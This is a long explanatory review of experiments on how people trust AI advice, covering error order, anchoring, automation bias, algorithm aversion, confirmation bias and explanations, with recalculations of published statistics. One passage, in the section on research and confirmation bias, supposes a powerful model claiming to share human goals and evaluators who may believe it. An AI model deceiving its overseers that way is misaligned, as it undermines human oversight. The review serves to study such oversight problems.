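A minor error made almost no difference to trust wherever it came, but a severe one lowered it, most of all when it came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Another, who had seen the error first, said the AI went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

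Freel and colleagues attribute the low score of 2.72 to recency bias, the tendency to give the latest events too much weight. They warn that a designer could inflate trust by ending a session with correct answers. A late minor error didn't lower trust at all, which suggests that the low score wasn't caused by a more reasonable suspicion that the AI was getting worse, since a minor error should have raised that suspicion too.

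### How much of this is an order effect

The fairest test of order compares people who saw a severe error first with people who saw it last, and these groups differed by 0.26 points. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error is about ±0.27 points, so the difference could just about be due to chance. The two groups that saw no error differed by 0.14 points, even without the mistake that was meant to distinguish them.

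The significant differences between individual groups that Freel and colleagues list don't settle the matter. Each compares a severe last error with a minor error or no error, so it mixes the effect of order with the effect of severity or of seeing any error. When the researchers excluded participants who saw no error, the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors also weakened (*p* = 0.08; chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 8% of the time).

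The published statistics have another problem. Freel and colleagues report an effect size of 0.04 for severity, meaning that it accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust left over after the other factors. This figure should follow from the *F* value, which compares variation between groups with variation within them:

effect size = (*F* × *d*₁) / (*F* × *d*₁ + *d*₂)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the degrees of freedom, which depend on the numbers of groups and people. For severity, the formula gives 4.28 / (4.28 + 348), or about 0.01, but the averages printed in the table imply about 0.04.

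The *F* values probably come from a comparison within one role and one timing instead of across the whole experiment. The same analysis produces a figure for the overall level of trust. With 364 people and these averages, that figure should be about 3,600, but the published one is 195, which is about right for a single group of 23.

If so, the evidence about severity is stronger than the *F* value suggests, and the evidence about timing is weaker. Among people who saw an error, average trust was 2.92 after a severe one and 3.27 after a minor one, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Average trust was 3.11 when the error came at the beginning, 3.16 when it came at random and 3.01 when it came at the end. Chance would produce differences at least that large about a quarter of the time, although Freel and colleagues report a significant effect (*p* = 0.047).

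The paper also concludes that people were more sensitive to late, severe errors in the military role, because individual groups differed significantly only in that role. But compared with no error, a severe last error lowered trust in both roles, by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 in the moderator role. The test of whether the whole pattern differed between the roles found no significant difference (*p* = 0.58). With 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't settle whether high stakes make order matter more.

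### Why a severe error can rightly lower trust

Suppose a minor error by the claims model costs $100 and a severe one $1,000. After one error in 14 files, a reviewer should expect errors in 12.5% of future files, whichever kind she saw. But she has also learned something about the kind of error the model makes. If she began with no idea what share of its errors were severe, one severe error should raise her estimate of that share from a half to two thirds, and one minor error should lower it to a third. The expected loss per file is then:

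- After a severe error: 0.125 × (2/3 × $1,000 + 1/3 × $100) = $87.50
- After a minor error: 0.125 × (1/3 × $1,000 + 2/3 × $100) = $50.00

The higher expected loss is a good reason to delegate less, and it would still be $87.50 wherever the error came in the pile.

Freel and colleagues' combined trust score doesn't show whether severe errors lowered people's estimates of accuracy. Three of its 12 statements are about risk, such as whether the person must be cautious when using the AI. Someone who rated the AI one point riskier on each of those, and changed no other answer, would lower her average by 0.25. That is most of the 0.35-point gap between severe and minor errors, and rating the AI as riskier could be a sensible reaction to severe errors.

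Participants may not have needed to judge the severity of the errors themselves. In the paper's sample feedback, participants read that the AI had made "a very minor misclassification", so some of the difference could come from how the error was described.

### First impressions

Two earlier experiments found that errors at the beginning damaged trust more than later ones. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods with labels that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. One group saw all the right labels first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology.

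Order affected only the people with that training, who reported much higher trust on average if the right labels came first. However, they rated their trust after every five photographs, and Nourani and colleagues averaged all eight ratings. By the rule used above for the 14 files, an unbiased person's estimates of accuracy at those eight points would average 75% with the right labels first and 21% with the wrong labels first. The difference in average trust therefore isn't evidence of bias.

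The accuracy estimates participants gave after the last photograph are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same labels. Trained participants gave significantly higher estimates if the correct labels had come first. A belief that the AI was changing can't explain this, since an AI that ends with 21 errors in a row seems to be getting worse and one that ends with 19 correct answers seems to be improving. One trained participant noticed the improvement, but added that "by then I distrusted the system's" outputs. The final trust questionnaire, however, showed no significant effect of order (*p* = 0.055).

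The untrained participants overestimated the AI's accuracy in either order, probably because they couldn't recognise the errors, so early ones didn't give them a bad first impression. Jones and colleagues similarly found that people adjusted to an AI's record only when they learned the correct answers.

The other experiment used a real AI that searched cooking videos. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the AI recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Students who began with the AI's weak points later underestimated its accuracy on the things it recognised well, compared with those who began with its strong points.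 The two groups' estimates for the things it recognised badly didn't differ significantly.

Students who began with the strong points also judged more of the rules incorrectly. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, meaning the students accepted the AI's output without giving enough weight to evidence against it. But these students also reached the hardest rules at the end of a 20-minute task, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. The two groups made about the same number of searches.

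Students who started with the weak points said they had used the AI's explanations less, which might suggest lower reliance. But the analysis appears to treat three ratings from each of 54 students as coming from 162 different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The students also chose their own searches, so they didn't all see the same outputs, and a bad start could have changed which evidence they looked for as well as how they judged it.

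### A larger study with almost no effect

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had drawn a box either around a face or in the wrong place. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

In the first experiment, the AI placed 60% of 40 boxes correctly. For one group its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed the same. Afterwards, participants rated the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.06 in the group where accuracy improved, 3.13 where it declined and 3.11 where it stayed the same. With about 120 people per group, these results make it unlikely that a decline lowered ratings by more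 than about 0.2 points.

The order of errors had a small effect on behaviour. When the AI misplaced the box on a difficult photograph, participants' final boxes overlapped with the AI's by an average of 19% if the AI was improving, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small first-impression effect, but the lower overlap may be partly reasonable. The improving AI made most of its errors in the first half, when it was wrong more often than right and participants had little reason to follow it.

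In the second experiment, the AI was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate in the first session, depending on the participant, and 60% accurate for everyone in the second. Between sessions, the researchers told participants that the AI was being updated. The AI's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how closely people followed it in the second, or on their final ratings. Participants may have treated the updated AI as a new one, which would be sensible.

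### Why the results differ

What people remember when they give a rating may partly explain this. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. The arm succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Participants rated its competence after each video, then played a short memory game and rated the robot's overall competence.

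The six ratings of individual videos averaged about the same whether the failures came first (3.46 out of 7), in the middle (3.73) or last (3.61). The overall rating was also similar when the failures came first (3.44) or in the middle (3.56), but it was much lower when they came last (2.18). Some people may have given a low overall rating because they thought the robot was breaking down, but the question was whether it "was competent at completing its tasks", which is about the past. Each group had only about 18 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

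The time between the last error and the measurement could also matter. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which a large early error substantially and persistently reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while a late error had a smaller, temporary effect. Freel and colleagues measured trust soon after the last image, when a temporary drop would still be near its largest. If they had added 20 correct classifications after the late error, or measured trust again a week later, the drop might have disappeared.

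A strong reaction to errors isn't enough to explain any of these results. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises research in which trust fell sharply after a machine's failures and rose slowly after its successes. If the reviewer of 14 files counts one error as four, her estimate falls from 87.5% to 14 / 19, or about 74%, but it is the same whether the error came early or late.

Order matters only if a file's position affects its weight. If each file counts for 10% less than the one after it, her estimate is 87% with the error first and 79% with it last. If early files count for more, an early error lowers her estimate more than a late one. People might both form a lasting opinion from the first few cases and react strongly to the latest one, and these tendencies could partly cancel out.

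The tasks also differed in ways that could explain the near-null results:

| Study | What went wrong | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Freel and colleagues | One false alarm in 14 images | Lowest after a severe last error |
| Luebbers and colleagues | Two failures and two partial successes in six videos | Lower after last failures |
| Nourani and colleagues, insects | 21 wrong labels in 40 | Lower accuracy estimates after early errors, among trained people |
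| Nourani and colleagues, kitchen videos | Poor recognition of some items | Lower accuracy estimates for well-recognised items after a weak start |
| Pesenti and colleagues | 16 misplaced boxes in 40 | No difference |

The errors in the face task were minor, since a misplaced box on a blurred photograph harms nobody. Minor errors had no clear order effect in Freel and colleagues' experiment either, so the two results agree better than they first seem to. The AI's decline in accuracy was also harder to notice in the face task, where it was still right 40% of the time in the second half. By contrast, the insect labels were all wrong in one half of the session, and the robot failed completely in its last two videos.

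Control over the output may matter too. Participants in the face task could correct each box. *When Algorithms Err* found no significant effect of error timing when people had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions. Pesenti and colleagues point out that participants in the kitchen study couldn't correct the AI.

Whether a study finds an effect on trust can also depend on the measure it uses. *Judging Robot Ability* reports six studies in which 2,660 people played a competitive game against a robot. Rare, odd behaviour changed their stated opinions of the robot's competence, but indirect measures of their impressions changed only when such behaviour was fairly common. A student experiment in a conference collection from the Berlin University Alliance found that people considered an AI less trustworthy after a late error than after an early one, but gave its advice about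 the same weight. An auditor who asks reviewers to rate a model just after a spectacular failure may therefore record a larger change in trust than the reviewers' later use of the model would show.

None of these experiments varied severity, control and the delay before the rating in the same study. The role of memory has the most direct support, because Luebbers and colleagues collected both kinds of rating from the same people. Asking for a percentage instead of a general impression might not remove an order effect, since the trained participants in the insect study gave different percentages after seeing the same 40 labels.

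## How prior beliefs and one's own answer change trust

The reviewer of 14 claims started with no idea how accurate the model was. But most reviewers have some opinion of AI before they open the first file, and many work out their own answer before they see the model's. Both can change how they judge the same output. A person who follows or doubts an AI because of what she already believes is biased only if she gives its answer more or less weight than it deserves.

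### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring means starting from a number or answer one has seen and adjusting it too little. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. Any influence from the wheel was a mistake because its number was irrelevant to the question, but an AI's answer usually carries some information.

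Suppose the claims model is right on 85% of claims and a reviewer on 70%. Each claim has two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| Reviewer wrong | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The reviewer and the model disagree on 360 claims, and the model is right on 255 of them, or about 71%. If the reviewer switches to the model's answer every time they disagree, she gets 850 claims right, compared with 700 if she never switches. Without further information, always switching is the best she can do, though someone who saw her abandon 360 of her own answers might call her anchored.

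She may have further information about a particular claim. If her chance of being right on it is *h* and the model's is *a*, then the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

*a* × (1 − *h*) / [*a* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*) × *h*]

This is above 50% whenever *a* is greater than *h*. If she has good reason to be 95% sure, the model is right in only about 23% of such disagreements, and she should keep her answer.

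The calculation assumes that the adjuster's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, but a model trained on adjusters' past decisions may make the same mistakes they do. If the adjuster and the model are both wrong on 105 claims instead of 45, with the same overall accuracy, they disagree on only 240 claims, and the model is right on 195 of them (81%). Shared mistakes therefore give the adjuster more reason to switch to the model's answer when the two disagree, but they make agreement weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

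*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) raises a similar objection to two experiments that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, with help from an AI. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the first experiment's main task, however, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. Workers with 25 seconds per prediction rejected the reversed predictions more often than workers with less time, which the researchers took as a sign of reduced anchoring.

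Collins argues that the workers had reason to believe the 85% figure, and that using credible information isn't a bias just because the information is false. In the second experiment, people with the AI did better than people without it on the cases it got right, but worse on the cases it got wrong. They could avoid the loss on the wrong cases only by ignoring the AI altogether.

This is a good objection to the evidence, but it doesn't show that the workers weren't anchored. A fairer test would give everyone the same AI answer, some before they form their own and others after. Any systematic difference between the two groups' final answers would then come from the order, not the information.

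People also rarely know an AI's accuracy as exactly as this calculation requires. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that people who receive only a verdict from an opaque algorithm may not treat it as evidence of known strength. The 71% is therefore a standard for someone who knows both accuracy rates, and a reviewer who doesn't know them could reasonably switch more or less often.

### Automation bias

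Automation bias means giving too little weight to evidence against a machine's output. It can arise when people switch from doing a task to supervising it, because people who only monitor a system pay less attention to each case. Another cause is the belief that machines are especially competent or impartial. To distinguish automation bias from sensible deference, researchers need a task in which people have enough evidence to correct the machine themselves.

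In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers such a task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or to an AI. They also varied whether the exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8, making the suggested grade too harsh, or had one correct answer and deserved a 2, making it too lenient.

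The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the deserved one. When the suggested grade was 3 points too harsh, teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 if it came from the AI. Teachers therefore corrected a little over half of the colleague's error and a little under half of the AI's.

Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap for the AI after adjusting for the teachers' age, experience, region and other characteristics. Without these adjustments, the averages differ by 14%. The margin of error around the adjusted figure runs from about 8% to 36%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

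This difference is hard to justify as respect for the AI's knowledge, because teachers only had to count the correct answers. Either the AI or a colleague could have been applying a marking rule missing from the checklist, so suspecting such a rule doesn't easily justify the difference either. The stakes were low, though, because no real student received the grade.

For lenient suggestions, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI's. After adjustment, the distance with the AI's label could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 points smaller to 0.4 points larger, so this result alone doesn't show that the label had no effect. A combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the suggested grade was too lenient or too harsh. Teachers also left larger errors in lenient grades than in harsh ones under both labels. Every group saw a suggested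 grade, so we can't tell how much of any remaining error came from anchoring on the 5.

It is less clear why teachers deferred to the harsh AI. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence. In the paper's statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect, supposedly because the AI label made the grader seem more able. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even when the grade was harsh. These two claims can't both be right as stated. Teachers also rated ability after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

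People don't necessarily trust machines more than humans. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Half of the participants saw guidance labelled as coming from an AI, and the rest saw guidance labelled as human. Both kinds of guidance were right exactly half the time. Participants agreed with the AI-labelled guidance on 48.4 faces on average and with the human-labelled guidance on 46.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were also about equally accurate, at 66% and 67%.

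Participants agreed with 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the incorrect, and Pearson and colleagues conclude that they used it strategically. However, people who ignored the guidance and were right 67% of the time, the researchers' baseline for this task, would agree with 67% of the correct guidance and 33% of the incorrect. The guidance seems to have raised agreement by about 9 or 10 percentage points whether it was right or wrong. There is little sign that participants could tell good guidance from bad, beyond their partial ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones.

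Among people who saw the AI label, those with fewer negative views of AI were worse at telling the faces apart. The researchers found no such relationship for human guidance. But they measured attitudes after the task, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

People did not accurately report how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had "always" used it agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces, so an auditor can't depend on reviewers to report their own automation bias.

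Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely on them automatically, which it calls automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes grading students, as well as assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. A model that only sorts insurance claims isn't clearly covered.

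Under the Act's original timetable, the article was to apply to these listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. An organisation that depends on the article should check which date is in force.

### Algorithm aversion and overcorrection

Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of a human's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, when they reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people prefer algorithmic judgement, and called this algorithm appreciation. Both can occur, because people may expect machines to be very accurate and then be disappointed when they aren't.

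People can also give an algorithm too little weight because they prefer their own judgement, even when they don't prefer other humans' advice to the algorithm's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

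These mistakes can work against each other. Suppose a harmless shadow on an X-ray looks like a disease to both the radiologist and the AI. If the radiologist treats the two opinions as independent, she counts the shadow twice and becomes too sure that the patient has the disease. If she also gives the AI too little weight, she becomes less sure, but that second mistake will make her judgments worse on other scans.

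Collins argues that people more often adjust an AI's answer too much than too little. He reanalysed a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify it. Among those who chose to use it, people who could change ten of its forecasts made them less accurate on average. When people could make only limited adjustments, their changes made the forecasts neither more nor less accurate.

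Wanting to intervene can still be reasonable. An insurance adjuster may know that a storm hit one street and missed the next, while the model is given only the postcode. Refusing to let her change anything would waste that knowledge. A record showing that her changes usually make the model's answers worse would be evidence against letting her intervene. Agarwal and colleagues found that extra information about the patient helped radiologists, so people may have useful information even if they combine it badly with the AI's prediction.

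Jones and colleagues found that people at first favoured an AI's advice over a human's, but the human advisers may have argued less well. To test whether the "AI" or "human" label alone makes a difference, researchers have to ensure that both advisers perform equally well.

### More confidence in an AI than in an equal human

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments. In most of them, participants watched a person and an AI make choices, then rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices the same way, so the person and the AI were equally accurate and fast. The table shows the average ratings.

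| What participants watched | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, with the AI described as a robot | 54 | 46 |
| The same task at a fast, machine-like speed | 64 | 52 |
| The same task, with the AI described as a computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing which of two countries has more people | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy and competent than the person, except in the emotion task. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to whoever they believe is more accurate. They tested this with 57 people who first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better early record as more confident (59, compared with 55).

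The last result shows that beliefs about an algorithm's accuracy affect how much confidence people attribute to it, but it doesn't show that participants made a mistake. It was reasonable for them to keep considering the algorithms' earlier records, since nobody had told them that the algorithms were now equally accurate and they no longer learned which choices were right.

The difference between participants' ratings of AI and human confidence is harder to justify. In the first experiment, the researchers drew the confidence of both from the same distribution, so average ratings that differed by 8 points couldn't both be right. The gap shrank as participants watched more choices, but it didn't disappear. Participants may have partly underestimated people's confidence rather than overestimated the AI's.

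Participants also took quick answers as a sign of confidence, more strongly so for the robot. This habit is risky in an audit because a model's speed depends on its hardware and design as well as the difficulty of the case. If the claims model recommends payment in half a second, the reviewer can infer little from that speed about how certain the model is.

Another experiment in the series tested whether people act on such impressions. Fifty-two participants looked for the faint pattern themselves, saw advice from an algorithm or another person, and could then change their answer. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants changed their answers more often for the algorithm, but the published statistics don't fit this conclusion well. Participants changed their answer in about 30% of disagreements, but on the scale the analysis uses, the published averages imply rates of 87% for the algorithm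 and 61% for the person.

The averages would fit much better if they described how often participants kept their answers. Participants would then have changed only about 13% of their answers for the algorithm and 39% for the person, the opposite of the stated result. The raw data are public, so other researchers can check this. For now, the experiments are stronger evidence for a difference in attributed confidence than for a difference in advice-taking.

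### Optimism about single cases

A person's opinion of AI in general can also differ from her opinion of it on the case in front of her. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, asked 240 Americans to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on their age, education, occupation and working hours. Before starting, participants rated their own ability and the AI's. For each of 12 cases, they then rated how well suited they and the AI were to solving it, and decided whether to delegate it to the AI. They never saw the AI's answers or learned whether it was right.

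Participants' general opinion of the AI carried over to their ratings of single cases. Among participants with no extra information about the data or the AI, a general opinion 10 points higher was associated with case ratings about 5 points higher. Case ratings were also about 10 points above participants' own general opinion on average, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism".

The figures don't show that people overestimated the AI, although the name suggests they did. Average case ratings ranged from 68% to 75% across the experiment's four groups, while the AI had been right on 77% of the cases used to validate it. This suggests that participants' general opinions of the AI were too low and that their case ratings were more accurate. The comparison is rough, because a rating of how "well suited" the AI is doesn't have to equal its accuracy.

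The 10-point difference could also come from how the questions were asked. Participants gave their general opinion by agreeing or disagreeing with three statements on a seven-point scale, but rated single cases on a slider from 0% to 100%. The change of scale can't easily explain the whole difference, because participants rated themselves on the same two scales and showed no such difference. Still, people may use the scales differently when they think about a machine. An auditor who wants to test for optimism should use a percentage scale to ask both how often the model is right in general and how likely it is to be right on a particular claim.

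### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that supports what one already believes. In an audit without known correct answers, that belief may be the reviewer's own answer, in which case a model seems accurate to her when it agrees with her and faulty when it disagrees.

Lu and Yin (2021) ran three randomised experiments for *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. When people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases where they were confident. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

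Using agreement in this way isn't foolish. If a reviewer is right with probability *h*, the model with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

agreement rate = (1 − *h*) + *a* × (2*h* − 1)

How often a reviewer agrees with a model is better evidence of the model's accuracy when the reviewer is more accurate herself. If she is right 95% of the time, a 10-point rise in the model's accuracy raises their agreement rate by 9 points. If she is right 70% of the time, the rate rises by only 4 points, and if she is guessing, it doesn't change. People who pay most attention to the cases they feel sure about are therefore using the most informative ones if their confidence is justified, but often it isn't. Jones and colleagues' participants were right on only 55% of their most confident answers, and at that level a 10-point rise in the model's accuracy would raise agreement by just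 1 point.

Overconfidence also distorts the estimate. Suppose the reviewer is right 70% of the time and agrees with the model on 64% of claims. The formula puts the model's accuracy at 85%. But if she believes she is right 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 68%, because she blames the model for disagreements caused by her own mistakes.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. In the earlier example where both were wrong on 105 claims, they agreed on 76% of claims, and from that rate the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 115%. Their shared answer was right 86% of the time, compared with 93% when their mistakes were unrelated. A reviewer who doesn't know about the overlap will be too reassured by agreement.

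Even when the reviewer's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, their agreement is an imprecise measure of the model's accuracy. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time, an estimate based on agreement over 100 claims has a margin of error of about 24 points either way. With the correct answers to those claims, the margin is about 7 points.

People can also react unevenly to agreement and disagreement. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes an earlier experiment in which participants bet on their own judgements after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it. Disagreement should normally have the larger effect on people who already think they are probably right. If the reviewer is 70% sure of her answer and the model is right 85% of the time, her confidence should rise by 23 percentage points if the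 model agrees and fall by 41 if it disagrees. Bets don't translate exactly into probabilities, and the partner wasn't an AI, but this uneven reaction is better evidence of confirmation bias than a preference for models that agree would be.

Agreement within an AI system can have a similar effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice that combined separate judgements based on different kinds of input. The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether those judgements agreed or conflicted, but participants followed it more when the judgements agreed. They had some reason to do so, because in everyday life two sources that agree are often more likely to be right. But parts of one AI system may share an underlying model and repeat the same mistake. If the claims model reaches the same conclusion from a form and a photograph, a reviewer shouldn't count this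 as two independent judgements without testing whether such agreement predicts correct answers.

### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

Reviewers who don't know the answer can look for evidence. This matters for scalable oversight, the study of how people can evaluate AI systems that may know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether online research helps people catch such a system's mistakes.

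The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer and an argument from the language model GPT-4, updated their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was actually right on 75% of the questions.

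Participants were more confident in the model's answers after their research than before it, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But it didn't make them more accurate than the model. Participants who received only the model's answers got 74% of the questions right, and those who also received its suggestions for what to research got 73%. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours.

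Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became surer of the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its statements. For example, a reviewer might feel surer that an insurance claim is valid after confirming that the policy covers storms and that there was a storm on the date of the claim, even though neither fact shows that the storm caused the damage. The misplaced confidence also appeared among the 39 participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

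The result looks like a bias, but misleading evidence could also explain it. People who find informative evidence and weigh it properly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers, unless the evidence itself misleads them. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of online text, so a question it got wrong may be one on which websites are confusing or mistaken. A person who researched that question with an open mind could then have reached the same wrong answer.

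Ten other people answered the questions with online research alone and got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. This suggests that seeing the model's answers neither helped nor hurt much overall, even though the model was more accurate than participants' unaided guesses. The group was too small to conclude much more, and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%. A larger group would show whether people who haven't seen the model's answer also become more confident in the wrong option on questions the model gets wrong. If they do, the sources are misleading; otherwise, the model's answer is probably affecting how people search or interpret the results.

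Recchia and colleagues also warn that hiding the model's answer may not be enough if an evaluator can guess it. They give the example of an evaluator judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator knows what the model would say, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so capable at everything else. Their experiments didn't test this situation, but participants who saw the model's answers had a similar reason to defer to it, because they knew it was usually right.

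## How explanations, accuracy figures and audit labels change trust

The manager knows the claims model only through what other people give her, such as an account of how it works, a figure for its accuracy or an auditor's badge. Any of these can change her trust while the model stays the same. That isn't necessarily a bias, because a description can contain real evidence. By Bayes' rule, it should raise her trust only if she would be more likely to see it for a good model than for a bad one:

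odds that the model is good, afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of seeing this if the model is good / chance of seeing this if it is bad)

Suppose she thinks at first that the model is as likely to be good as bad. If 90% of good models and 30% of bad ones would come with such a description, the odds become 3 to 1 that the model is good, so she should be 75% sure of it. If every vendor supplies an equally pleasing description, good and bad models are equally likely to come with one, and her opinion shouldn't change.

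### Showing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explaining how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model added up amounts for an apartment's features, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw this formula and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but with one exception the predictions were the same for everyone.

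People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Both groups would have done better if they had just used the model's predictions.

The most important test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms but didn't adjust for the lack of extra bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. The table shows whether people who saw the formula corrected such prices less than people who didn't.

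| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Less correction with the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one tenth as high, closer to the American median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | About 400 | No warning | Yes |
| 4 | About 400 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | No clear difference |

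Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so many numbers to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring. Participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who knew the formula may have guessed a high price and stayed close to it. But anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment didn't ask for one, and people without the warning still corrected the price less if they saw the formula.

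The evidence that the warning solved the problem is mixed. In the fourth experiment, seeing the formula made no difference for the original three-bathroom apartment once people had read the warning. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, people who saw the formula still corrected the price slightly less, though this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The published statistics suggest that the warning clearly reduced the formula's effect for the original apartment, but it is uncertain whether it did so for the smaller one.

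The formula's figure of $350,000 per bathroom gave anyone who thought about it a good reason to doubt this apartment's price, yet people who saw the formula stayed closer to that price. Similarly, a reviewer might study how much weight the claims model gives to receipts, dates and weather reports without noticing that the claim is for river flooding in a ninth-floor flat.

### Whether explanations raise trust on average

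In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, mainly of non-generative AI, and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this correlation "moderate" in the abstract but weak in the results section. Weak is the better description, since only about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with differences in explainability.

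The correlation also varied from study to study by more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, so their standard deviation is √0.009, or about 0.095. If they are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them should lie in the range

0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095 = 0.01 to 0.38

So in some settings explainability and trust may be almost unrelated, and in others the correlation may be nearly twice the average. Atf and Lewis say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, which don't normally produce a correlation, so it is unclear how those studies contributed to this estimate.

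These correlations don't prove that explanations cause trust. A person who already likes a system may rate its explanations more generously. Even if explanations do affect trust, the average effect would be hard to interpret, because a good explanation should raise trust in a good model and lower it in a bad one. If people trusted half the systems too little and the other half too much, ideal explanations might leave average trust unchanged. Researchers can tell whether an explanation improved someone's judgement only if they know how much trust the model deserved.

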